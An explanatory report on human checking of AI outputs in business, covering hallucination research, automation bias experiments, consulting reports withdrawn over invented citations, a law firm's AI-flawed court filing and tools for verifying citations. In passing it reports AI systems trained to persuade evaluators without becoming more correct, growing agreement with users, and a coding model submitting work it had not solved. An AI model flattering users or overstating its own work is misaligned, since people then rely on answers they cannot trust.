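# Human verification of AI outputs in business: checking factual claims, generated code and security recommendations

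## What it means to verify an AI output

A large language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of what came before. Developers train it on a very large body of writing and code, then adjust it to follow instructions. Businesses use such models to draft reports, write software and advise on security problems. The output is usually good but sometimes wrong, and most companies rely on a person to catch the errors.

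Verification means checking an AI output against evidence that does not depend on the AI's own claims, before anyone relies on the output. The reviewer, who does the checking, is usually a person and occasionally a second AI system.

### Why fluent output can be wrong

The best-known kind of error is the hallucination, in which a language model states as fact something that has no basis in any source. It may cite a court case that does not exist, for example. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates in three attempts, all of them wrong.

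Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation is statistical. A model can learn to spell words it has rarely met because spelling follows patterns. If a birthday appears once or never in the training text, the model has no pattern from which to work it out, yet a date is still the most likely continuation of the sentence. They compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, and show that a model's error rate in writing is roughly at least twice its error rate in sorting an even mix of the two. For facts without a pattern, the sorting error rate is close to 50%, as it would be with random guessing, so the error rate in writing is close to 100%. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training.

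Later training should remove such guesses, but the usual scoring rewards them. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one in ten chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would average minus 0.8 points, and "I don't know" would score higher.

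Human preferences have the same effect. People who rate answers during training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators but no more likely to be correct.

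Polish is a poor sign of accuracy in AI output. A person who writes a tidy page with precise figures has often taken care over the content too, because both take effort. A language model produces a tidy page whether or not the content is correct. Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026), in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*, advise readers not to treat a confident tone as evidence of correctness.

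Some familiar errors are becoming less common. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague retested 50 widely cited weaknesses of language models by running the original prompts on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. According to a Russian press account by Губайловский, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, nearly half of the weaknesses had practically disappeared and the newest models hardly ever invented a reference, but the tendency to agree with the user had grown. Many systems now also search the web or run code before answering, but as Sharpton and colleagues point out, a model can misread a source it has found, and code that runs can still compute the wrong thing. A reviewer who only confirms that a cited report exists will therefore catch fewer and fewer of the errors.

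One correct answer also doesn't guarantee that the next will be correct. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes ten weeks of asking leading chatbots the same questions every day. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current, and a few changed when the question was repeated. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has built a test of how often models get easy questions right every time, and that the best model scores 92.4%.

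### Proofreading, approval and asking the model

Proofreading checks a text against the rules of the language and for consistency with itself. It catches errors such as a misspelt name or a total that differs between two pages. It does not catch a false statement written in correct English, and language models rarely make mistakes in grammar or spelling.

Approval is a decision by someone with the authority to release the work. That person may have verified the work or only read it quickly, and the signature doesn't show which. The consultancy BCG says that when AI output comes without supporting evidence, approvers usually have to either do the research themselves, which cancels the time saved, or accept whatever seems generally right. BCG expects most to do the second.

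Asking a model whether it is sure gives a reviewer some information but does not verify the output. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, however, holds that models systematically overestimate their own correctness. Even if models are reasonably calibrated, a high confidence score does not replace checking, though a low one can help a reviewer decide what to check first. For citations, Sharpton and colleagues rule out asking the model at all, because it will confidently confirm references it has made up. If the model answers with a link to a web page, the reviewer can use the page as evidence after opening it.

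The model's second answer is not an independent check. A check is independent if its errors don't share a cause with the errors in the output or in earlier checks. If two checks each miss one error in five for unrelated reasons, both will miss the same error one time in 25. If they fail for the same reason, one error in five still gets through despite the second check. Bengio and colleagues warn that AI agents built on the same underlying model may fail together in this way. Sharpton and colleagues therefore treat agreement between models from different providers as weak evidence of accuracy. They find disagreement more useful because it points to a specific claim for a person to check.

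### Four basic checks

The simplest check is to compare the output with a source. If a draft cites a supplier's annual report for the claim that revenue rose by 12%, the reviewer opens the report, finds the revenue for both years, and confirms the increase. The reviewer also checks that the figures cover what the claim is about, such as the whole company rather than one division.

A reviewer can also check code by running it. Suppose an AI system writes a function that gives 10% off orders above £500. The reviewer tries an order of £600, which should come to £540, then one of exactly £500, then an empty order. Sharpton and colleagues recommend testing inputs with known answers, boundary values and missing data, because the danger is a program that runs without an error message but returns a wrong result. The test has to come from outside the AI system. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*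 (Jarmak, 2026), a technical review, cites a comparison of four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted work in every trial, but an external check found that it had solved the task in 44% of trials.

A calculation with no published answer needs to be redone by a different method. For example, a model might calculate that a price rising by 4% a year will be 20% higher after five years. Multiplying five by four again only reproduces the mistake. Calculating the price year by year in a spreadsheet shows that it reaches 1.217 times its original level, a rise of nearly 22%.

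Some outputs depend on facts that nobody has written down, so verifying them means asking someone with independent knowledge. For example, if an AI assistant advises closing a network connection that appears unused, the engineer who set it up may know that the payroll provider uses it on the last day of every month. An engineer who has only read the assistant's summary cannot provide this check, because they have no information that the assistant lacked.

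### Misses, false alarms and escaped defects

A check can go wrong by reporting a problem that does not exist (a false alarm) or by failing to report a real one (a miss).

| | The check reports a problem | The check reports no problem |
|---|---|---|
| The output contains a real error | Error caught | Miss |
| The output is sound | False alarm | Correctly passed |

An escaped defect is an error still in the work when someone delivers or uses it. A miss becomes an escaped defect unless a later check catches the error. Defects also escape when nobody checks the work or when someone overrules a correct warning.

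How reliable a warning is depends on how common errors are. If 20 of 1,000 outputs contain an error, a check that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs will catch 18 errors, miss two and raise 49 false alarms. Nearly three out of four warnings will be wrong, even though both percentages make the check look accurate. People who receive those warnings may well start to ignore them, and then more errors will go uncorrected.

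The same terms apply to AI tools that only produce warnings, such as a program that searches code for security flaws. The tool raises a false alarm when it reports a flaw that does not exist, and the reviewer makes a miss when they dismiss a report of a real one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. Psychologists first described it in aviation, where computers had taken over much of the work of watching instruments. It can cause commission errors, in which someone follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

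In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how often people miss events that a computer aid fails to announce and how often they follow its wrong instructions. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, keeping it on course while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the experimenters had told them that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not.

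The students who had the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for those without it, so taking it away would have done more harm than the bias did. They also underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. The usual first remedy, telling people that a system makes mistakes, would have told these students something they already believed.

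Professional pilots also showed automation bias in simulated flights. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but this was a correlation found afterwards. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared, which is a reason to distrust a reviewer's later account of what they checked.

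In medicine, automation bias also appears in work that more closely resembles office review. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave 120 medical students nine imaginary patients and a list of medicines to prescribe for each. Every list contained one seriously unsuitable medicine. Without computer alerts, students missed it in 49% of cases. A correct alert cut that to 8%. When the system gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead, students missed the danger in 78% of cases and withheld the safe medicine in 64%. The instructions told students to double-check every alert, and a drug reference was available on the same screen.

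Specialists can also be misled by wrong AI advice, even when they have long experience. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice and provide little evidence about error rates in a hospital. The review raises the concern that fluent language makes people more likely to accept wrong advice. None of the studies it covers tested this directly, but experiments with language models have since begun to examine it.

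### What checking costs

Whether people correct an AI's mistakes depends on effort as well as trust. In an experiment with 2,784 people that Bengio and colleagues cite, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. A language model produces a figure, a legal argument, a code change or a security warning in seconds or minutes, but some of these take much more work to check than others.

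A reviewer can quickly check a figure that has a precise citation by opening one document and reading one line. Without the citation, checking the same figure can take an afternoon, and the reviewer may still not know whether the number is false or just hard to find.

Verifying a legal argument involves several checks. Confirming that a cited case exists takes a minute. Confirming that the judgment supports the sentence citing it means reading the judgment. A lawyer who knows the field has to assess whether the whole argument holds and whether it omits a decision that goes the other way, which may take nearly as long as writing the argument would have.

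A computer can do the first part of checking a code change with almost no effort from the reviewer, by running the tests. Jarmak describes a reviewer who has a short change and a full set of passed tests but still cannot tell whether the tests exercised the behaviour that matters. In a large codebase, the reviewer may also need to understand parts of the program that the change never touches.

False security warnings can take longer to rule out than true ones take to confirm. A reviewer can often prove that a warning is correct by building the affected version of the software and triggering the flaw. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the warning is false, because the reviewer may have tried the wrong input.

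Nobody can check everything to the same depth. Sharpton and colleagues suggest basing the effort on how easy the output is to check, how well the reviewer knows the subject, and how much harm an error would do. Spot checks are enough for low-stakes work in a familiar field, but work outside the reviewer's competence needs an outside expert, however reasonable it looks. These criteria help reviewers set priorities but not decide how many minutes to spend; the case on financial documents gives a formula for that.

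The ten cases are consulting reports with invented sources, a court filing that passed internal review, experiments on reviewers who see an AI's arguments, the checking of financial documents, code that project maintainers rejected although it had passed its tests, a software company that doubled its output, Amazon's 2026 outages, security reports to the curl project (a widely used data transfer tool), AI advice to close security alerts, and a database of false citations in court. They were chosen because together they cover factual text, code and security advice, and because each gives evidence of what checking caught, what it missed or what resources it took.

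## Consulting reports with invented sources: checking factual claims one by one

In October 2025 KPMG International, which coordinates one of the "Big Four" accounting and consulting networks, published a report on how companies use AI to serve their customers. It focused on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. One chapter gave examples country by country and cited 45 sources. KPMG took the report down in June 2026, after outsiders looked up those sources.

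### Where the KPMG citations led

The outsiders worked for GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, five of the 45 citations accurately identify a real source. Another 28 have a paraphrased title or a false detail, such as the wrong author or date, but still lead to a probable match. The remaining 12 are too vague to trace. One gives only the name of the retailer Alza.cz, the title "AI-enhanced Retail Logistics" and a year.

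GPTZero also compared the 33 traceable sources with KPMG's claims. Its labels add up as follows.

| | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citation (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong title or other false component (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 flawed ones. A reviewer who corrected only titles and authors would have left every unsupported claim in place.

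KPMG wrote that the Swiss bank UBS used AI agents in investment advice, risk management and compliance monitoring. The citation for this claim was one of the accurate ones, to a real magazine article about the bank's use of a Microsoft platform, but GPTZero found nothing in the article about agents. UBS said KPMG's statements were "factually incorrect".

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding false citations, and some of its labels are debatable. It labelled one source on Mercedes-Benz as only partial support because a human researcher would hardly have chosen such a poor source, which is a complaint about the source's quality rather than its content. However, Financial Times reporters verified the errors for *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI* and obtained replies from the organisations concerned. In addition to UBS's reply, Swiss Federal Railways called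 the claim about it inaccurate, and Transport for London called the one about it misleading. NHS Greater Manchester, part of the UK's health service, said the claim about it did not really match the press release behind it.

The replies confirm that four of the examples were wrong or unsupported, but not GPTZero's totals or its suspicion that nobody at KPMG had checked the report. KPMG said it was investigating and that it expected its people to validate content and verify sources when they used AI.

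### EY Canada's loyalty study

A month earlier EY Canada, part of another Big Four network, had withdrawn a 44-page study of fraud in customer loyalty programmes. EY consultants had used the study to promote cybersecurity services, according to the International Accounting Bulletin. Consulting.ca's *EY Canada takes down study after apparent AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that GPTZero judged 16 of the study's 27 references to be hallucinated. EY told Information Age that it was reviewing how the study came to be published.

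Many of the 16 judgements rest partly on dead links, which don't prove on their own that a source was invented, because websites move and delete pages. Other evidence is stronger. The EY instalment of GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* traced a nonexistent McKinsey "Loyalty Economics Report (2022)" to a post on a British financial technology site, which had listed it six months before EY did. Anyone who searched for the title could have found that post and mistaken the same error for confirmation.

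The study also contradicted itself, which a reviewer could have found without opening any of its sources. On page 4, the world's loyalty points are worth $200 billion, and 30% to 50% of them go unused. On page 10, the unused points alone are worth $200 billion. If at most half of all points go unused, the total would have to be at least $400 billion.

### Deloitte Australia and the dispute over its findings

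Deloitte's case went further than the other two because a client had paid for the work. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the firm, for about AU$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by his colleague Lisa Burton Crawford. In *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), he recalled knowing at once that something was wrong. Patrick, in *Law lecturer Christopher Rudge slams Deloitte's government-funded report written with AI*, counted ten references to the nonexistent book.

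The legal errors were harder to excuse as slips. Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a Federal Court decision in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case about automated welfare debts. The Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte report suspected of containing AI invented quote* (2025) reports that the decision contains neither those paragraphs nor the quotation. The case number Deloitte gave belonged to an unrelated migration case. *Amato* had also ended in consent orders, which record what the parties agreed, but Deloitte treated it as a case the court had decided after argument.

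Deloitte explained in a letter, which the Department of Finance released, that staff had used AI tools just before delivery to shorten a summary of the court case and to complete and format the citations. They had given the tool a full source list and the draft citations. Staff had been trained to compare AI output with source material, but their review corrected only some of the errors. In an apology to the client six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) accepted that the appropriate review processes "were not followed".

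If the first letter is right, the formatting step damaged references that would have passed a careful check of the draft. The final text is the one that needs checking.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released a letter in which it asked Deloitte to return its last payment of AU$97,587.11, about 22% of the contract. It later confirmed the refund to CFO Dive. Deloitte maintained that its corrections did not affect the findings or recommendations, and the department kept the recommendations unchanged. Rudge countered that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI" and Deloitte had not disclosed this at first (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*).

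Rudge's answer needs some qualification because the AI work on the system's code was separate from the work on the citations. The department, as the client, had agreed to the code work, although readers of the first version did not know about it. An invented book is therefore poor evidence that the code analysis was wrong, though it is a good reason to check that analysis too.

Deloitte's position is weaker on the legal material. After the first news story, the firm supplied replacement references, including chapters that Janina Boughey of the University of New South Wales had written with Burton Crawford. Boughey told the Australian Financial Review that the chapters did not support one of Deloitte's statements and might support two others only in a general way. She did not think the statements came from reading the work. Deloitte's assurance about the findings also came from a review under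 its own chief risk officer, which missed some errors. A newly corrected version replaced the corrected report on February 3, 2026, according to the web page for the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

Neither a general assurance nor general distrust settles which recommendations are sound. For that, someone has to trace each one back to its evidence.

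### A procedure for checking one claim

The errors in the three reports suggest seven questions to ask about a factual claim. Software can help answer most of them, but all seven require some human judgment.

| Question | What software can do | What a person has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| What are the single claims? | Propose a list | Whether the list includes what the sentence implies |
| Does the source exist? | Test the link and search for the title | Whether a missing source is invented or hard to find |
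| Is it correctly identified? | Compare the author, title and date with a catalogue | Which source the writer meant |
| Does it support the claim? | Find a quoted passage and suggest a verdict | Whether the passage, read in context, supports the whole claim |
| Is it current? | Find the date and any newer edition | Whether the facts may have changed since |
| Do the figures agree? | List every figure in the document | Whether two figures measure the same thing |
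| Does the organisation confirm it? | Draft the question | Whom to ask and how far to trust the answer |

KPMG's claim about the NHS can go through all seven. According to KPMG, NHS Greater Manchester has AI agents that forecast which patients will return to hospital, decide who needs care first and handle referrals automatically. That sentence contains three claims about tasks. It also implies that the work is done by AI agents rather than simpler software, and that they are already in use. A source could support one of these claims and not the rest. KPMG also described an Emirates chatbot called Sara that could talk to passengers and change their flights. According to GPTZero, Sara is a robot that can talk to passengers to some extent but cannot change a booking.

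KPMG's reference for the NHS claim was "AI Solutions for Lung Cancer Diagnosis", dated November 2024. GPTZero found a press release on that subject under a different title, so a source does exist. The invented McKinsey report shows why a reviewer should find the document itself and not rely on seeing its title in someone else's reference list.

The reviewer should then correct the reference. GPTZero judged both the title and the author to be wrong. A wrong author can matter even when the source is easy to find, because the author's identity affects how much weight a source deserves. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that KPMG credited Transport for London with a post by a blogger in Surrey. A blogger's opinion of what the transport authority might do with AI is much weaker evidence than the authority's own account. If the reviewer cannot tell which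 source the writer meant, they should return the claim to the writer, who can supply the document or delete the sentence.

Then the reviewer reads the source and compares it with each part of the claim. The press release is about an AI tool for diagnosing lung cancer. The Financial Times found nothing in it about agents that carry out the tasks KPMG listed, so all three claims fail this check.

It helps to record how a claim differs from its source, because the repair depends on the difference. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts citation errors into nine kinds. A reader can find four of them by comparing the wording closely: a changed number, a reversed finding, a changed name or other detail, and a standard technical term turned into an odd paraphrase. Another four require the reader to understand the source: a narrow finding stretched into a broad one, a general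 finding narrowed, a source that supports only part of the claim, and a source that doesn't support it at all. The ninth kind covers everything else. A changed number needs a correction, but a claim without any support, such as the NHS claim, needs a new source or has to be removed.

The press release was also nearly a year old when KPMG published. Even if it had announced AI agents for referrals, the reviewer would still have needed to find out whether the hospitals had started using them. For a claim about AI agents at the Japanese railway JR East, KPMG cited a much older press release, from 2019. Such products were not yet on sale then, and the release did not mention AI. EY's study gave two different periods for an 89% rise in fraud attacks on loyalty programmes, since 2019 on one page and between 2018 and 2019 on another.

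The NHS claim contains no figures, so the reviewer has none to compare across the document. When a claim does contain figures, the reviewer lists each one with what it measures and the period it covers. Two different numbers do not always contradict each other. KPMG's report said 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority", and GPTZero objected that a KPMG survey published the same month gave 71%. But the 71% was for AI as "a top investment priority", and an executive can have several. GPTZero acknowledged that there might be a plausible explanation. The report attributed the 55% only to "KPMG research", so the reviewer should ask KPMG for the survey question behind it.

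The last step is to ask the organisation itself. Staff at NHS Greater Manchester know which systems they run, so their answer is an independent check, which another web search may not be. The spokesperson said that the claim didn't align with the press release, but didn't say that no such agents exist, so the right verdict is "unsupported" rather than "false". The reviewer can ask a narrower question, such as whether any AI system currently automates referrals, or replace the sentence with one the press release supports: Greater Manchester led the national introduction of an AI tool to speed up lung cancer diagnosis.

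Organisations can have reasons to exaggerate or play down their use of AI. UBS's flat denial is still strong evidence, because KPMG had no competing source from inside the bank.

### How well software can check citations

Programs are good at checking whether an academic reference exists. In *GhostCite* (2026), researchers asked language models for references and had a program look up about 332,000 of them. The program rejected half. The researchers then checked 400 accepted references and 400 rejected ones by hand. All the accepted references were real, and the program had correctly rejected 392 of the others. Four of the eight wrongly rejected references were to sources other than papers. Business reports cite mostly press releases and web pages, so the same method would probably reject more real references there.

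Other checkers do worse. *CiteAudit* (2026) tested several on 3,586 real references and 2,500 false ones, and found that most had trouble catching the false references without also rejecting real ones. GPTZero says its own tool catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations, but acknowledges that it raises more false alarms because it flags anything it cannot verify online. Such a tool is useful if someone has time to check what it flags.

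Testing whether a link works is even simpler, but less informative. EY's reference for the invented McKinsey report linked to McKinsey's home page, and another, for an article on breaches of loyalty programmes, linked to a general list of TechCrunch articles. Both links would pass a test that only checks whether a page loads. Searching a source for a quoted passage is a better test and would have exposed Deloitte's court quotation immediately, but it doesn't show whether the writer has left out a sentence that changes the meaning.

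Software is much less reliable at deciding whether a source supports a claim. *RefVerifier* (2026) describes a system that checks the references in a scientific manuscript. The system found all the claims that needed checking and matched every citation to the right entry in the reference list, but when it chose among four verdicts on whether the source supported the claim, it was right 71% of the time.

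Researchers at PwC, also one of the Big Four, got similar results in a harder test. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) built a long report with 624 pairs of claims and citations and planted enough errors that the source supported the claim in only 18.4% of pairs. Eight language models then judged each pair. The researchers scored them using F1, which combines the share of a model's approvals that were correct with the share of sound citations that it approved. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on factual support, and the differences between them were within the margin of error. A model that scored 0.75 and approved bad citations as often as it rejected sound ones would be wrong about one in four of the citations it approved. That share should be lower in a document with fewer bad citations.

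More expensive models did not reliably do better, and no model was reliable on the difficult cases. Leung and colleagues had first asked six models to label the pairs, and a person decided the 115 cases in which the models disagreed about factual support. Each model matched the person's decision in between 43% and 67% of those cases.

The eight judges in the PwC test were released by early 2026, but newer models have trouble with the same errors. Liu and colleagues tested eight models, some from later in 2026, on 1,453 citations, most of which contained errors that researchers had deliberately inserted. Every model had the most trouble with errors that require understanding the source. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised its score for naming the kind of error by 13 points on average, but its score for deciding whether there was an error by only 1.4 points.

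Such checks are needed because AI systems often cite sources that don't support their claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues, in which the cited sources didn't support about 30% of individual statements by GPT-4o with web search. People make the same mistake without AI. Liu and colleagues cite a review of medical papers, all published by 2015, which found that about 25% of citations misreported their source and that nearly half of those errors were serious. A reviewer who applies the procedure only to passages that look machine-written will miss the errors that people made.

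## A court filing that passed internal review: why several reviewers miss the same error

Law firms rarely leave a court filing to one person. A junior lawyer may write the draft, a colleague may check the citations, and a partner reads and signs it. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, an elite Wall Street firm, told a bankruptcy judge that a court filing containing hallucinated citations had passed its internal review.

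### The motion and the letter

The firm represented liquidators whom a British Virgin Islands court had put in charge of 30 companies connected to the Prince Group, which US authorities describe as a transnational criminal enterprise. On April 9 the liquidators asked the US Bankruptcy Court in Manhattan for emergency powers to protect assets and obtain documents in the United States. Part of the request was *ex parte*, meaning the judge could grant it without hearing the other side first.

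Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. Andrew Dietderich, a Sullivan & Cromwell partner, learned of them on the evening of Thursday, April 16. He phoned Boies Schiller the next day to thank them and apologise. On Saturday he wrote to Chief Judge Martin Glenn, admitting that the motion contained AI hallucinations and attaching a list of corrections (Sullivan & Cromwell, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*, 2026).

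The New York Times counted around three dozen errors, according to the ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI*. The list has 42 entries, some with several corrections each. Only 21 entries concern the motion. The rest concern other documents in the case, and the firm does not believe that AI caused those errors. The number of hallucinations is therefore well below 40, but Dietderich did not mark which errors came from AI.

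Checking only that each case exists would have missed some of the errors. The motion cited *In re Soundview Elite*, a real decision, but gave the wrong volume, pages and year. It also presented a sentence about the risk to the companies' assets as a quotation, and the corrected version replaced that quotation with a paraphrase. The decision was relevant, and Glenn later cited it himself.

The firm had several safeguards. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm checked that they had. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything", and failing to verify AI output independently breached firm policy. The office manual repeated the instruction. The firm also had policies and training for reviewing legal citations, whether or not anyone had used AI.

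Dietderich wrote that the lawyers had not followed the AI policies and that the citation review had missed both the AI's errors and some made by people. He did not name the AI tool or say who had used it, how many people had reviewed the motion, or whether any of them had opened the cited cases. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the reviewers looked at the sources and missed the errors or never looked. More careful reading might prevent the first kind of failure, but preventing the second requires a way to notice that a check was not done. Dietderich wrote that the firm had begun a full review of the circumstances and was considering changes to its training and review.

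Glenn held a hearing on April 22 and granted the corrected motion the next day. His 36-page opinion, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, does not mention the AI errors or impose a sanction. Sullivan & Cromwell kept the client. On June 11 the court formally recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings, as the firm reported in *S&C Represents Joint Provisional Liquidators of Prince Group in Global Recovery Efforts* (2026).

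Boies Schiller's check worked partly because it was independent. Its lawyers were motivated to doubt the motion and had no reason to rely on Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers. But an opponent sees a filing only after it has gone to court, and if Glenn had granted the *ex parte* request immediately, Boies Schiller could not have objected beforehand. Opponents can also make the same mistake. In *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario*, Amir (2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI to argue it.

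### Why three reviewers can be little better than one

Suppose a set of documents contains 1,000 errors, and three reviewers in turn each catch 80% of the errors that reach them. The first reviewer leaves 200 errors, the second leaves 40 and the third leaves eight. That is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8% of the original number.

The calculation holds only if the three checks are independent. If the second and third reviewers assume that the first checked the citations, and open none of the sources themselves, as many as 200 errors remain, or 20%. The table also shows two cases in between, in which the later reviewers open half the sources and errors are spread evenly.

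| What the second and third reviewers do | Errors left by the first | Errors left by the second | Errors left by the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both open every source | 200 | 40 | 8 |
| Each opens a different random half | 200 | 120 | 72 |
| Both open the same half | 200 | 120 | 104 |
| Neither opens any | 200 | 200 | 200 |

When both later reviewers open the same half of the sources, only the first reviewer looks at the rest. This could easily happen if two senior lawyers both concentrate on the most important cases.

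These figures are illustrative, but they help in judging the Sullivan & Cromwell motion. If each of its 21 entries counts as one error, the draft would have needed about 2,600 errors for 21 to get past three independent reviewers who each caught 80%. A single motion is unlikely to contain that many, so whatever review took place did not work like the first row of the table.

One reason is that people at each stage trust the others. In *Jordan v. CHA* (2025), a lawyer who had used ChatGPT to help draft a motion said she knew ChatGPT could hallucinate, but not that it could make up whole citations. She also knew that three other partners would review her work before it was filed. A drafter in that position may check less because others will check later, and the partners may assume she has read the cases she cites.

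Reviewers can also trust the software. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a junior lawyer who apparently used AI to research and write an argument and did not confirm that it was valid. Her supervisor believed that the firm had recently bought an AI-enhanced version of Westlaw, a legal research database. A supervisor who thinks that text comes from a reliable database has less reason to look up the cited cases.

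A shared deadline can weaken every layer of review, because a late draft leaves everyone after the drafter less time to check it. In a Delaware case, local counsel said he had received a brief at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its false citations. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was also urgent, although Dietderich did not blame the deadline.

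Reviewers can also miss the same errors when they have plenty of time and do not trust each other. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 errors are visible on the page and the other 200 appear only when someone opens a source. Three people who read for style and argument can each catch up to 800 errors, but they will all miss the same 200, as would a fourth person who read the same way.

It is therefore better to give reviewers different tasks than to ask each of them to "review" the document. One can open every source and follow the steps for checking a claim, another can search for decisions that go the other way, and a partner can concentrate on the argument. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a check that went outside the document. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, opposing lawyers were suspicious of some court transcripts, obtained an independent one and found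 39 discrepancies. They then contacted the transcriber whose name and signature were on the suspect transcripts and learned that she had not produced them.

After a warning, reviewers should also check the whole document. Ehrlich (2025) describes a brief in which none of the lawyers or their staff had checked the citations. A special master, appointed by the court to handle part of the case, could not find two of the cited cases and told the firm. The firm removed those two the same day and assured him that it had dealt with the problem, but it left the other false citations in place.

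### A corrected draft and the wrong file

Careful checking does not help if someone then files a different version. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), a lawyer sent Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal a petition full of false citations, including one to a decision that court never issued. The court dismissed the petition on June 30 and ordered him to explain himself.

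He replied that he normally used AI to research and write a first draft, then verified every citation and revised the text. He said he had done this here and removed all the false citations, but had made his final edits to the wrong version and filed the AI's original draft. The court did not decide whether this was true. It held that filing the wrong draft did not excuse the failure to verify the citations in the filing, and on August 12 it referred him to the Florida Bar for possible discipline.

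He promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct draft, but that depends on the same person noticing the same kind of mistake. Version control, which keeps each saved version of a document under its own identifier and records who changed what, is more reliable. Hopkins argues that an approval should apply to one specific version, so that a later change is visible.

An office can do this with a file fingerprint, a short code that a program calculates from a file's contents. The reviewer approves the final PDF, and the program stores its fingerprint with the reviewer's name and the time. Whoever submits the document runs the program again on the file before sending it. If even one character has changed, the codes will differ and the file goes back to the reviewer, who checks the differences between the two versions. This would have stopped the lawyer from filing the AI's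 draft by mistake. It would also have drawn attention to the late changes that, by Deloitte's account, damaged the references in its Australian report.

Version control would not have fixed the petition. The court noted that even the supposedly corrected draft failed to mention that Florida courts had no jurisdiction over this kind of appeal, a point settled since at least 1979. Checking every citation in a document cannot reveal a case that the document leaves out, so someone has to search for missing cases separately.

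### The duty to verify

A lawyer who signs a filing is responsible for its contents, no matter who or what drafted it. In US federal courts, this duty comes mainly from Rule 11, under which a signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a March 31, 2026 ruling in a case where lawyers blamed a clerk for filing an earlier version of their brief. The court called this a "blame game" and held that lawyers need to read the cases they cite and review their subordinates' work before filing.

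Florida has since made the duty more explicit. Under an amendment in the Florida Supreme Court's *In re* (2026), anyone who signs a filing after June 15, 2026 represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule applies to people without a lawyer too, whether or not the signer used AI. Sanctions range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case. The signer certifies that a document has good grounds only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", but the new sentence about authorities has no such qualification, so a partner who honestly believed that a colleague had checked the citations could still have made a false representation.

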